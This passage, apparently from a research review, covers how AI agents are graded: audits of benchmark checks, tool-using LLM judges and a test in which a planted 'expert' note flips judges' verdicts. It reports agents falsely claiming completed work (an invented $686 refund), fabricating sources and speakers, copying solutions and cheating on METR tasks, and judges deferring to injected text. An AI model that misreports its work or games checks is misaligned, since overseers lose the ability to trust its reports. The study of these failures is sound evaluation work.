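The three reviewers agreed well on 15 traces they all labelled, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (a measure like kappa that also works for more than two people). But they read each judge's explanation before deciding whether it was right, so a fluent explanation might have persuaded them too.

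*Counsel* can't show whether judges accept agents' accounts too readily. The reviewers examined only the steps that judges had flagged, which kept the work to 20 to 30 minutes per trace. If a judge accepts an agent's claim that a bad step was fine, it doesn't flag the step, so the reviewers don't assess it.

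## Audits of outcome checks

Advani measured judges against τ²-bench's outcome check, so the accuracy of his results depends on the accuracy of the check. The check is a program that compares two databases, so an agent's confident closing message doesn't affect it. But a person wrote the program, and it can reject valid work, accept invalid work, or accept a correct result that the agent reached in a forbidden way.

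### Rejecting valid work

The expert labels that Lù and colleagues collected for web agents can also test the benchmarks' own checks. On 1,106 runs, the experts agreed with 83.8% of the checks' passes, but the checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts passed. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, passed 83% of those runs, while the checks caught more of the failures. The published figures imply that the checks passed about 4% of the runs that the experts failed, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

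One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that gives the right answer in a full sentence fails, because the check accepts only the words "Acadia National Park". When the task is to answer a question, the outcome is the agent's written answer, so even an outcome check can depend on its wording.

Such errors don't affect every agent equally. These are success rates on WebArena, in percent:

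| Agent | Experts | Outcome checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 4.0 |

The checks wrongly ranked the Qwen agent above the GPT-4o agent, as did the GPT-4o judge. A developer who saw the same ranking from both the checks and the judge would have had good reason to trust it.

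*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined only runs that the checks had marked as failures, 93 from Lù and colleagues' collection and 57 from OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Two language models reviewed all 150 traces, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every trace on which the models disagreed. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the check had rejected it. Another 7 runs (4.7%) were on broken tasks, such as one that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery.

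So about 15% of these failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10% to 22%. (The 44% figure for the web checks is instead the share of successes that they missed.) The reviewers often disagreed about individual runs. On the 104 shared traces, the share of verdicts that each reviewer considered wrong ranged from 8% to 20%.

The two studies agree closely on WebArena. Dong and colleagues' reviewers found that the check had wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs (22%). Lù and colleagues' published rates imply that the checks failed 229 WebArena runs, of which the experts passed 55 (24%). A judge that always agreed with those experts would therefore seem to have a false-pass rate of 24% when measured against the checks.

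Errors of this size could account for much of a measured false-pass rate of 20% or 30%, but not for GPT-4.1-mini passing 92% of the runs that failed the check in Im's study.

Checks that inspect records may do better than checks that compare text. In WorkArena, a set of tasks in business software, the checks read fields in a database, and Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. But OSWorld's checks also read the final state, and they rejected 8 of 57 runs in which the agent had found a valid solution that the check's designer hadn't allowed for.

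### Two audits of coding tests

Software engineers screened the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for such problems before its release. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks the company audited had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and a test that rejects correct solutions is one reason a model would keep failing. The rate of flawed problems in this sample therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 of the 138 were flawed, which is 16% of the full set. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362.

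At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't specify. One test imports the function `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if the function has any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that such mismatches can arise even when the instructions and tests each look reasonable on their own.

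A flawed test can also reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an undocumented parameter, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A pass on such a problem may reflect the model's training data more than its ability to fix bugs.

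OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of all 731), and engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages are shares of the whole set, but both are based on the assumption that the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag are sound.

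A model can still pass some broken tasks. Otherwise no model could score above about 73%, yet the best score had reached 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests that cover too little and so accept incomplete fixes. These make up 4.1% of the benchmark by the researchers' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Even a model that passed all of these and every sound task would score below 77%. The best model must therefore also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading descriptions, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by having seen the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions.

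Newer benchmarks can have similar faults when their designers try too hard to make them difficult. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark for physics research, identifies checks designed to keep pass rates low as a major source of defects. The contributors of each task read three runs by GPT-6 Astra and found correct results that the automatic check or a reviewing agent had rejected.

### Accepting invalid work

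An auditor can test whether a check accepts bad work by giving it work known to be wrong. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Veritas* for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. They made near-misses by removing one step from each task's reference solution or slightly changing one argument. They also tried doing nothing.

The check caught every wrong version on 89 tasks. On another 33, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it caught 53% of a task's near-misses. On the remaining 24, all from the airline domain, the correct response changes nothing in the database, as when the agent should refuse a request. For 23 of these, the check also requires no particular information in the agent's messages, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

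If the airline's policy had barred the refund in the running example, and the check were one of these 23, the run would pass because the database would match the goal. The agent's claim that it had refunded $686 would still be false. A judge would be right to fail the run, but a researcher who relied on the check would record that verdict as a false fail. Some of the runs counted as true successes in Advani's test could be like this, which would make the judges' AUROC look worse than it was.

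Zhang and colleagues' test shows which runs the check can miss, but not how often agents produce them. Real agents rarely do nothing, and may not make the mistakes the researchers chose.

Coding tests can also be too lenient. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit that found that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests that accepted wrong patches. They cite another in which a program that solved no tasks scored 100% on three coding benchmarks, because the checks relied on results from an environment that the agent could alter.

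Some checks don't inspect the outcome. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that a tool in MedAgentBench, a benchmark for work with clinical records, reports a write that it never makes, and that the grader accepts this report as evidence. Because no record changes, the benchmark's scores for such tasks measure whether the agent composed the right request. That may still be useful to measure, and the audit doesn't claim that the defect altered any particular published score.

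*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ComtradeBench's own scorer gave fabricated output and correct output the same mark, 0.98. When the auditors compared both with the right answers, the fabricated output scored 0 and the correct output scored 1. The auditors also tested the τ-bench shop with a corrupted database write, and the benchmark's check correctly scored that run as 0.

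### Accepting a forbidden route

To measure how often τ-bench passes corrupt successes, in which the agent breaks the rules on the way to the right result, Cao and colleagues ran agents built on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on its shop and airline tasks, four times each. GPT-5 then judged every run, with access to the policy, the task's correct solution and the full transcript. It gave each run a 1 or a 0 on these criteria:

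- **Policy compliance:** the agent's actions follow the rules.
- **Policy faithfulness:** what the agent says about the rules is true.
- **Execution consistency:** the agent's claims match its tool calls.
- **Data faithfulness:** the prices, dates and other data it reports match the tool results.
- **Intent adherence:** it respects the customer's stated wishes.
- **Question fulfilment:** it answers the customer's questions or explains why it can't.

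If U is 1 for a run that the benchmark passed and 0 otherwise, the stricter score is

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf,

where each I is the mark on one criterion. A single 0 turns a success into a failure, which Cao and colleagues call gating. The table shows the effect on success rates.

| Agent | Retail, before | Retail, after | Airline, before | Airline, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
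| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes had at least one violation. Mistral did better than Kimi in retail before gating but worse after it.

Many of these violations aren't forbidden routes in the strict sense. GPT-5 broke the policy in 13 of its 32 flagged airline runs, Kimi in 14 of 36 and Mistral in 23 of 63. Those runs make up roughly 11%, 15% and 29% of each agent's airline successes, well below the headline figures.

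Most of the other violations were false or unsupported statements. In one run, Kimi told a customer that her new flight left at 5 p.m., although the tool result gave 11 p.m. It booked the correct flight, so the run passed. In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but still described her as Gold when it transferred her to a human colleague. The database was correct in this run too.

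Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge flagged and confirmed 124 as corrupt successes, with a rate of 94% to 95% for each agent. (Their text also gives the range as 92% to 95%.) In a separate random sample of 150 individual findings, they confirmed 134, or 89%. This is good evidence that a judge can find real violations when it has the policy, the correct solution and specific questions to answer.

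The review of 131 runs covered only runs the judge had flagged, so it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The reviewers also started from the judge's verdicts, which is easier than deciding from scratch. Im's annotators, who saw no verdicts, agreed poorly on whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-5 also judged its own runs along with those of other models, so its lead after gating could partly reflect leniency towards its own runs.

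The review also found faults in the benchmark. In one GPT-5 run, the agent correctly refused to cancel a ticket and offered to book a new flight, which the policy allowed. The customer agreed, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book the flight. The run passed, but it would have failed if the agent had booked the flight, because the database would no longer have matched the goal.

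### When the treatment of cheating decides the score

In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, found that the model's score depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. The score estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

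| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The same runs support estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

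Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a developer who wants to know what the model can do within the rules. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Any cheating that METR missed would also count as success.

### What an outcome check can settle

In the airline refund run, an outcome check can settle whether the booking is now in economy and whether a $686 refund exists. For questions like these, the check is better evidence than any account of the run if its designer has described every acceptable result and the agent can't alter the evidence. The audits show that widely used benchmarks often don't meet these conditions.

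The final database can't show whether the customer agreed before the agent changed her booking, or whether the agent told her the right amount. If the correct response was to change nothing, the database also looks the same whether the agent properly refused, did nothing, or falsely claimed to have issued a refund. Answering these questions requires reading the trace.

People also need the trace to find mistakes in the check. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their traces, one of the two language models found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. A developer who keeps only the pass or fail verdicts will have little chance of finding the wrong ones.

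## Experiments with judges that can inspect the environment

A tool-using judge can inspect what the agent left behind in the environment. This access improves many verdicts, but judges often collect the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. Developers hoped these judges would be nearly as reliable as outcome checks, without anyone having to write a separate program for each task.

### From a requirement to a verdict

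In the airline refund run, the judge would turn the customer's request into points it can check: her booking should be in economy, $686 should have been refunded to her card, and she should have agreed to the change beforehand. A call to `get_reservation_details` would return a business-class booking, one payment of $1,012 and no refund. Her agreement appears only in the trace, at line 10. The judge should fail the run because two of the three points are unmet, however confident the agent sounds in its closing message.

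A survey of such systems, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), defines them as judges that run checks and use the results before deciding. By that definition, a model that could call a tool but never does is still a transcript judge.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes some real examples. In one, a research agent had to name three films that opened in cinemas on the same day of 2024 in the United States and mainland China. It named *The Beekeeper* and gave January 12 as the release date in both countries. The judge found the matching requirement in the scoring rubric, opened three pages the agent had cited and compared the dates. One page listed January 12 for both countries, so the judge accepted the film.

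On another task, the agent had to collect every 2024 date from a folder of files into one list. The judge opened the list, read three of the source files and checked whether a few entries were in order. Spot checks can catch a wrong date, but the judge has to read every file to find a missing one.

The approach goes back to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), in which Zhuge and colleagues had three programming agents attempt 55 software tasks with 365 requirements in all. Three human experts, a transcript judge and a tool-using judge then assessed the results. Zhuge and colleagues reported that the tool-using judge was as reliable as the humans and far better than the transcript judge, though they tested it only on software development.

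It was reasonable to expect that tools would make judges rely less on the agent's account. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists the inability to check an assessment against the real world as one of the main limits of transcript judges. Looking something up in the environment removes that limit and can also take less effort than searching a long log for a missing call. But it only helps if the judge runs the right check and bases its verdict on the result.

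### Adding tools to the same judge

To measure the effect of tools, Shi and colleagues collected 516 traces from 155 tasks in web research, file and database work, and office software. For everything except web research, they replayed the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state, which the judge could then explore.

This table compares two judges with and without tools. The error rates are simple averages over seven groups of tasks. (In web research, they apply to single items in an answer, such as one film.)

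| Judge | Tools | F1 | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 59.0 | 37% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 72.4 | 26% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 64.5 | 38% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 77.3 | 34% | 15% |

F1 rose by about 13 points for both judges, but for different reasons. GPT-5-mini made fewer false passes and fewer false failures, and on spreadsheets its false-pass rate fell from 37% to 9%. DeepSeek mostly stopped failing good work. Its false-pass rate barely changed on average, and on web research that required many steps it rose from 21% to 36%.

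F1 does not count the runs a judge correctly fails. A judge that passed every run would score between 62 and 67 on the file, database and office tasks, and GPT-5-mini without tools scored below that in four of the five groups. Part of its gain with tools was therefore a recovery from a very low starting point.

Shi and colleagues conclude that tools consistently help when the underlying model stays the same, but their additional tests include exceptions. With tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7, and GPT-5-mini's F1 on broad web searches fell from 60.8 to 51.1 when it ran in a different agent framework. The choice of model also mattered about as much as the tools did. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools.

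### Having the evidence and using it

Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's remaining errors by where the judge went wrong. In every group of tasks, at least 78% of the errors came after the judge had called its tools. The judge either misread the tools' output or drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. Failing to call a tool, or calling the wrong one, was much rarer.

In one file task, the agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a separate folder. It left one copy of each in place. The judge confirmed seven pairs of duplicates and found that a strict reading required moving every copy, as the outcome check did. It still passed the run because it considered the agent's interpretation "defensible". The instruction is arguably ambiguous, but if a judge accepts any defensible reading, the criterion for success depends partly on which reading the agent chose.

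In another task, the agent had to fix a bug in a program for recognising objects in 3D. The bug was a wrong number in the size of one layer, but the agent changed something unrelated. The judge read the whole file and analysed at length whether the agent's edit made sense, but never checked the layer sizes. Shi and colleagues count this as misreading a tool's output. It looks more like the judge failed to work out what to check and based its search on the agent's edit.

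These errors show that a judge can inspect the right part of the environment and still miss the failure. They don't show whether tools make a judge less dependent on narration, because Shi and colleagues didn't vary what the agents wrote.

### Orderly runs with the wrong instruction

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses 166 hours of recordings of people, not agents, working on computers, so the traces contain screenshots and actions but no account of the work. Lù also led the earlier study of judges for web agents.

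Annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one requirement, then carried out both. Each recording is a success under its own instruction and a failure under the other, so Lù and colleagues could turn real, orderly work into failed runs by swapping the instructions. In one swapped case, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, recolours it and exports the finished design without any problems.

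After review, the benchmark had 1,373 tasks (523 successes and 850 failures), with a median length of 121 steps. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instruction from Qwen 3.6 27B, it judged about 99% of the runs successful, whether or not they were swapped. So the failures look as complete as the successes, and a judge has to find the one detail that doesn't match the instruction.

Eleven models served as judges, each in one or both of two setups. In one, the judge saw the whole trace at once, with reduced screenshots. In the other, it used tools to search the action log and open the screenshots it wanted, but it couldn't query a live environment. The table gives results, in percent, for the eight models tested in both setups, on the 528 hardest tasks. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50. An unusable answer counts as an error.

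| Judge | False passes, whole trace | False passes, tools | False fails, whole trace | False fails, tools | Balanced accuracy, whole trace | Balanced accuracy, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | 10.0 | 43.6 | 28.2 | 68.6 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3 | 10.3 | 30.0 | 34.4 | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.8 | 28.9 | 14.1 | 32.6 | 66.5 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 57.5 | 54.5 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 52.1 |
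| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5 | 34.6 | 6.2 | 24.7 | 77.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.1 | 47.8 | 4.8 | 22.9 | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.9 | 68.1 | 37.0 | 38.3 | 60.1 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.5 | 71.8 | 55.5 | 29.5 | 46.5 | 49.4 |

GPT-5.5 gained 12 points from tools and was the best judge overall. Lù and colleagues conclude that tools made open-weight models worse, which is true of three of the four in the table. The smaller Gemma model improved slightly but stayed below chance. The two Qwen models got worse because they marked more good runs as failures. Their false-pass rates fell a little, so a developer who cared only about false passes would still prefer them with tools.

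The Gemma models passed many more bad runs when they had tools, apparently because they looked at so little of the evidence. They opened about one screenshot per run on average, the minimum the prompt asked for, while GPT-5.5 opened 12 and Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30. A judge that receives the whole trace can't skip evidence in this way. The last screenshot was not enough on its own here, since a judge that saw only that and the instruction did no better than chance in a separate test.

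The size of the Qwen models' loss is uncertain. Lù and colleagues chose the hardest tasks by how often three other open-weight models got them wrong while using tools, which probably made the selection especially hard for similar judges with tools. Qwen 3.6 27B lost only 2.4 points on the remaining, easier tasks. Its score on the hard tasks also depended on the agent framework, with 71.6 in one and 51.2 in another.

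These traces contain no narration, so trust in an agent's words can't explain any of the false passes. The judge may be treating an orderly run as a sign of success, or it may be missing the pentagon.

### A false note from an expert

Brown and colleagues directly tested whether a judge with tools sticks to its findings when someone contradicts it. They gave four judges about 980 traces from five datasets: three from AJ-Bench (file, database and web-research tasks), SWE-bench Verified, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Depending on the task, the judges could run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web.

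In the control arm, each judge assessed a trace three times and the majority verdict counted. In the other arm, each judge did the same with an added sentence in its instructions that said a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite verdict. The expert had supposedly found unmet requirements if the judge had passed the run, or found that the agent met them all if the judge had failed it.

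The main measure is the harmful flip rate:

HFR = Pr[ verdict with the note is wrong | verdict without the note was right ].

Brown and colleagues used each dataset's own checks to determine which verdicts were right. These checks included the SWE-bench Verified tests, some of which OpenAI had found to be flawed. The rates below are calculated from their published counts. The last column gives accuracy when the note appears only on runs that the judge would otherwise have judged correctly.

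| Judge | Correct verdicts without the note | Overturned by the note | Harmful flip rate | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% |

The judge that was most accurate without the note was the least accurate with it. Brown and colleagues report that judges lost up to 40% of their correct verdicts, which fits the overall figure for Opus. Losses on single datasets were sometimes larger. Qwen, for example, lost 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on database tasks. The smallest loss was Sonnet's 3% on SWE-bench Verified, where it was judging runs by another copy of itself.

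Some of these flips would have happened without the note. If a judge passes a run 60% of the time, the majority of three attempts will be a fail in about 35% of cases. A second set of control verdicts would have shown how much of the flip rate comes from such borderline runs. But borderline runs can't explain the large differences between judges with similar accuracy, unless Opus was also far less stable than Sonnet.

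A panel of three models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, compared each flipped run with its control and assigned one of three explanations. The database tasks in Brown and colleagues' examples show two of them clearly:

- **Over-trust:** an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. With and without the note, the judge counted 200 new rows and found the fields correct. The control judge passed the run with 99% confidence. The other wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment" and failed it.
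- **Under-investigation:** an agent had to analyse a company's salary records but built its own table of 12 invented employees. The control judge counted about 240,000 current salaries in the real table and rated the work 25% complete. Told that the work was complete, the judge stopped at the invented table and rated it 95%.

The remaining explanation is hallucination. In one such case, an agent had sorted nine files by size, and the judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place. The judge still failed the run because it assumed a hidden check would look in a different folder.

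Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's. The two open-weight judges' flips were spread more evenly across the three explanations. Human annotators reviewed 97 flips without seeing the models' labels and attributed 73% to over-trust. They agreed with the models on 74% of cases (kappa 0.53). Most of the disagreements were about hallucination, which the models assigned nearly three times as often as the annotators did.

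So the two Claude judges' errors usually didn't come from missing evidence. But deferring to an expert can be reasonable. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time and an expert 90%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the judge is right in only a quarter of those cases, so it should usually defer. The judges had no way of knowing that this expert was invented. The database verdict is still hard to defend, because a judge that has counted all 200 rows has much better evidence than its average accuracy suggests.

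Brown and colleagues also found that the Claude judges flipped more often on runs where they took more turns. The correlations are weak (0.21 and 0.23) and don't show that further checking makes a judge more likely to flip. A judge may take more turns because its findings conflict with the note.

### How much this says about an agent's account

An expert's note in the judge's instructions has more authority than an agent's description of its own work. To see how much the note's position matters, Brown and colleagues varied it while Sonnet, the judge, checked 138 failed runs against a list of seven or nine possible error types. The note claimed that all of them were present. They measured the effect as the share of error types left unmarked without the note that the judge marked with it. If the judge had marked two of seven without the note and five with it, the effect would be three out of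 five, or 60%.

The note had an effect of 77% when it was in the judge's instructions and 43% when it was a single turn by the agent at the end of the trace. Repeating it in 25 turns throughout the trace did not increase the effect (42%). The note cited a domain expert even when it was in the agent's turn, so 43% may overstate the effect an agent could have on its own authority.

Notes that said the errors were "definitely" present had an effect of 62%, compared with 22% for notes that said they were "possibly" present. This result is more relevant to narration, because a confident agent may gain a similar advantage over a hesitant one. However, the test concerned claims of failure, and agents mostly overstate success.

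The direction of the note made a large difference to the pass-or-fail verdicts:

| Dataset | Correct passes turned into fails | Correct fails turned into passes |
|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench databases | 61% | 34% |
| AJ-Bench files | 50% | 18% |
| AJ-Bench web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five datasets, the note more easily persuaded judges to fail good work than to pass bad work. This is evidence against the idea that judges are simply lenient. One likely reason is that judges can more easily find support for a fail, since one unmet requirement is enough to fail a run but a pass requires meeting all of them.

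The right-hand column is the closer analogy to a false success, since both push the judge towards passing a failed run. SWE-bench Verified has the highest rate in that column. Brown and colleagues point out that the agents in those failed runs had often passed their own tests and typically believed they had succeeded. If so, the note matched the agent's account and some of the log, and only the hidden tests contradicted it.

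*Gaming the Judge* rewrote the agent's narration for transcript judges, but none of these experiments did so for a judge with tools. That experiment would directly test whether access to the environment stops a judge from relying on the agent's account. The expert note shows that a judge can override its own findings, but not how often an agent's claim would make it do so.

### Warnings and demands for evidence

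Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. A helpful flip is the reverse of a harmful one: the judge was wrong without the note and right with it. Without any remedy, the note caused harmful flips in 18% of correct verdicts and helpful flips in 30% of wrong ones. (The 18% is higher than Sonnet's 11% in the main counts.)

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
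| One-line warning not to defer to a stated verdict | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Evidence required for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that overturns unsupported fails | 16% | 29% |

The warning removed most of the harm but also more than half of the benefit. Warnings to transcript judges similarly eliminated some correct verdicts. Across the four judges, about a third of the helpful flips came from better investigation. In one of these, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, and the website blocked the judge. The judge assumed the claim was true without the note, but with it found an archived copy of the list, which didn't include the film.

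The warning prevents some corrections as well as some errors, so its net benefit depends on how many verdicts were right to begin with. Suppose 750 of 1,000 verdicts are right and each run carries a note that contradicts the judge. With no remedy, the note makes 135 right verdicts wrong and corrects 75 wrong ones, a net loss of 60. With the warning, it makes about 38 wrong and corrects 30, a net loss of about 8. If the notes came from real reviewers who were usually right, the lost corrections would matter more. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing exactly what the judge would face, so it may work less well against other kinds of misleading text.

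Requiring evidence from a judge that defers would produce a net loss of about 72 on the same 1,000 verdicts, slightly worse than doing nothing. A judge that has already gathered the evidence can cite it for either verdict. In one web-research task, the agent had to identify five Asian stringed instruments in a museum, and it called an erhu a huqin, the family the erhu belongs to. Both the control judge and the judge with the note looked this up and cited the same fact. The control judge passed the run because an erhu is a kind of huqin, and the judge with the note failed it because the museum's label reads "Erhu".

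## Checks computed from the event log

Asking a judge to cite evidence helps little if the judge still decides what the evidence means. A developer can leave less to the judge by splitting the agent's account into separate claims and having a program search the event log for an event that supports each one.

### The refund run, claim by claim

The procedure has four steps:

1. List everything the agent claims to have done or found.
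2. For each claim, write down the event that must exist if the claim is true.
3. Search the whole log for that event, and compare its arguments and result with the claim.
4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

The table applies these steps to the airline refund run. The agent didn't make the last claim, which is included as an example of an unverifiable claim.

| Claim | Event that must exist | What the trace contains | Verdict |
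|---|---|---|---|
| The price difference is $686 (line 9) | Results that give both fares | $1,012 at line 4 and $326 at line 6 | Supported |
| The customer agreed (line 11) | A yes from the customer after the offer | Her yes at line 10 | Supported |
| The reservation has been updated (lines 11 and 12) | A successful call to `update_reservation_flights` with her reservation number and the economy cabin | No such call | Contradicted |
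| A $686 refund went to her card (line 12) | A write whose result shows $686 going back to the card | Only a subtraction that gives 686 | Contradicted |
| The money will arrive within five days (invented) | A later entry in the bank's records | Nothing from the bank | Unverifiable |

A missing event contradicts a claim only if the log would have contained that event had it happened. Here the agent can change a booking only through the airline's tools, and the software records every call to them. If the agent could also have asked a colleague by email to make the change, the third and fourth claims would be unverifiable.

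If the log contained the update call, the program would still have to compare the call's details with the claim. A call that returned an error or changed another passenger's booking would not support the claim.

Software can search the log and compare the claims with it. Listing the claims usually takes a person or a language model, because agents can phrase the same claim in many ways, and a claim left off the list goes unchecked. Each lookup covers the whole log, which avoids the main weakness of judging one span at a time, where the judge may have nothing to compare a claim with.

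This procedure checks the agent's own claims against a record, so unlike Im's write rule, it doesn't require knowing what the task called for. The text classifiers never compare claims with a record. But the procedure tests only whether the agent's account is true. It would pass an agent that honestly reported failing, or one that accurately reported a forbidden cancellation, so a developer still needs another way to decide whether the agent did the task.

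### A real call behind an invented answer

In *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026), a post on the blog of Sentry, which sells monitoring software, a developer describes why the results matter. The developer had built an assistant to help people plan a conference visit, and asked it to name some famous speakers. The assistant's only data source for this kind of question was a tool called `getTracks`, which returned a conference track's name, colour and description, but no speakers.

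The assistant answered that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage. It also named a founder of Stability AI who doesn't exist. When the developer asked where Altman's name had come from, the assistant replied that `getTracks` returns the speakers for each session.

The trace lists `getTracks` as a tool the assistant used, so a program that checked only for a matching call would mark the answer as supported. The developer proposes a stricter check that requires every person named in the answer to appear in either a tool's output or the app's table of speakers.

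If the assistant had guessed the name of a real speaker, the name would match the table even though the assistant had never looked it up. Comparing the answer with the tool's output would catch the guess. Neither comparison would catch an assistant that found a real speaker but put her on the wrong stage, because the check covers only names.

### Whether the agent looked in the right places

A claim that something doesn't exist has to be checked against a different kind of event, a search thorough enough to have found it. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests such claims with 96 questions about a simulated company's records, including messages, tickets and shared documents. A configuration specifies where the agent should look, which records each employee's role can open and which events cause which others. Software can then score the agent without a judge.

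Some questions concern absence, such as whether anyone wrote a report after an incident. To justify a "no", the agent has to check every possible location for the report listed in the configuration. Searching only the ticket system isn't enough if reports belong in the shared documents.

Other checks concern what an employee could have known on a given date. If a customer first appears in a report on 12 March, the agent can't use that report to decide whether an employee could have known on 5 March that the customer might leave. It also can't use records that the employee isn't allowed to open in their role.

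The remaining questions are about whether one event would have happened without another. The agent has to identify both events and name the right mechanism. The configuration requires a cause and its effect to share an identifier, such as a ticket number, so two events don't count as linked just because one soon followed the other.

Each run gets an answer score for the final answer and a trajectory score for the evidence the agent consulted. For questions about absence, the overall score is

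S = (0.3 × answer score + 0.7 × trajectory score) × (1 − v)²,

where v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke a rule about access or dates. For questions about what someone could have known, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and for questions about causes they are equal.

In Flynt's main example, the agent had to determine whether a certain page in the company's shared documents was created on 2 March 2026. The page existed and was one of 11 records the agent should have checked, but the agent never opened it. It answered that there was no such page, and supported this with a meeting record and a different page.

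Flynt gave the question and the agent's answer to two language models. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.9 and credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the document system). ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. The software gave an answer score of 0.000 and a trajectory score of 0.273, for an overall score of 0.191.

We can learn little about transcript judges from this comparison, because neither model saw the agent's searches or the correct answer. The 0.000 means that the answer disagreed with the company's records, which anyone with an answer key could have found without the agent's searches. The example does show that a grader given only a well-written answer can credit an agent with a search it never made. But Flynt gives judges' scores for only this one question, so we can't tell how often that happens.

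### Rules about the order of events

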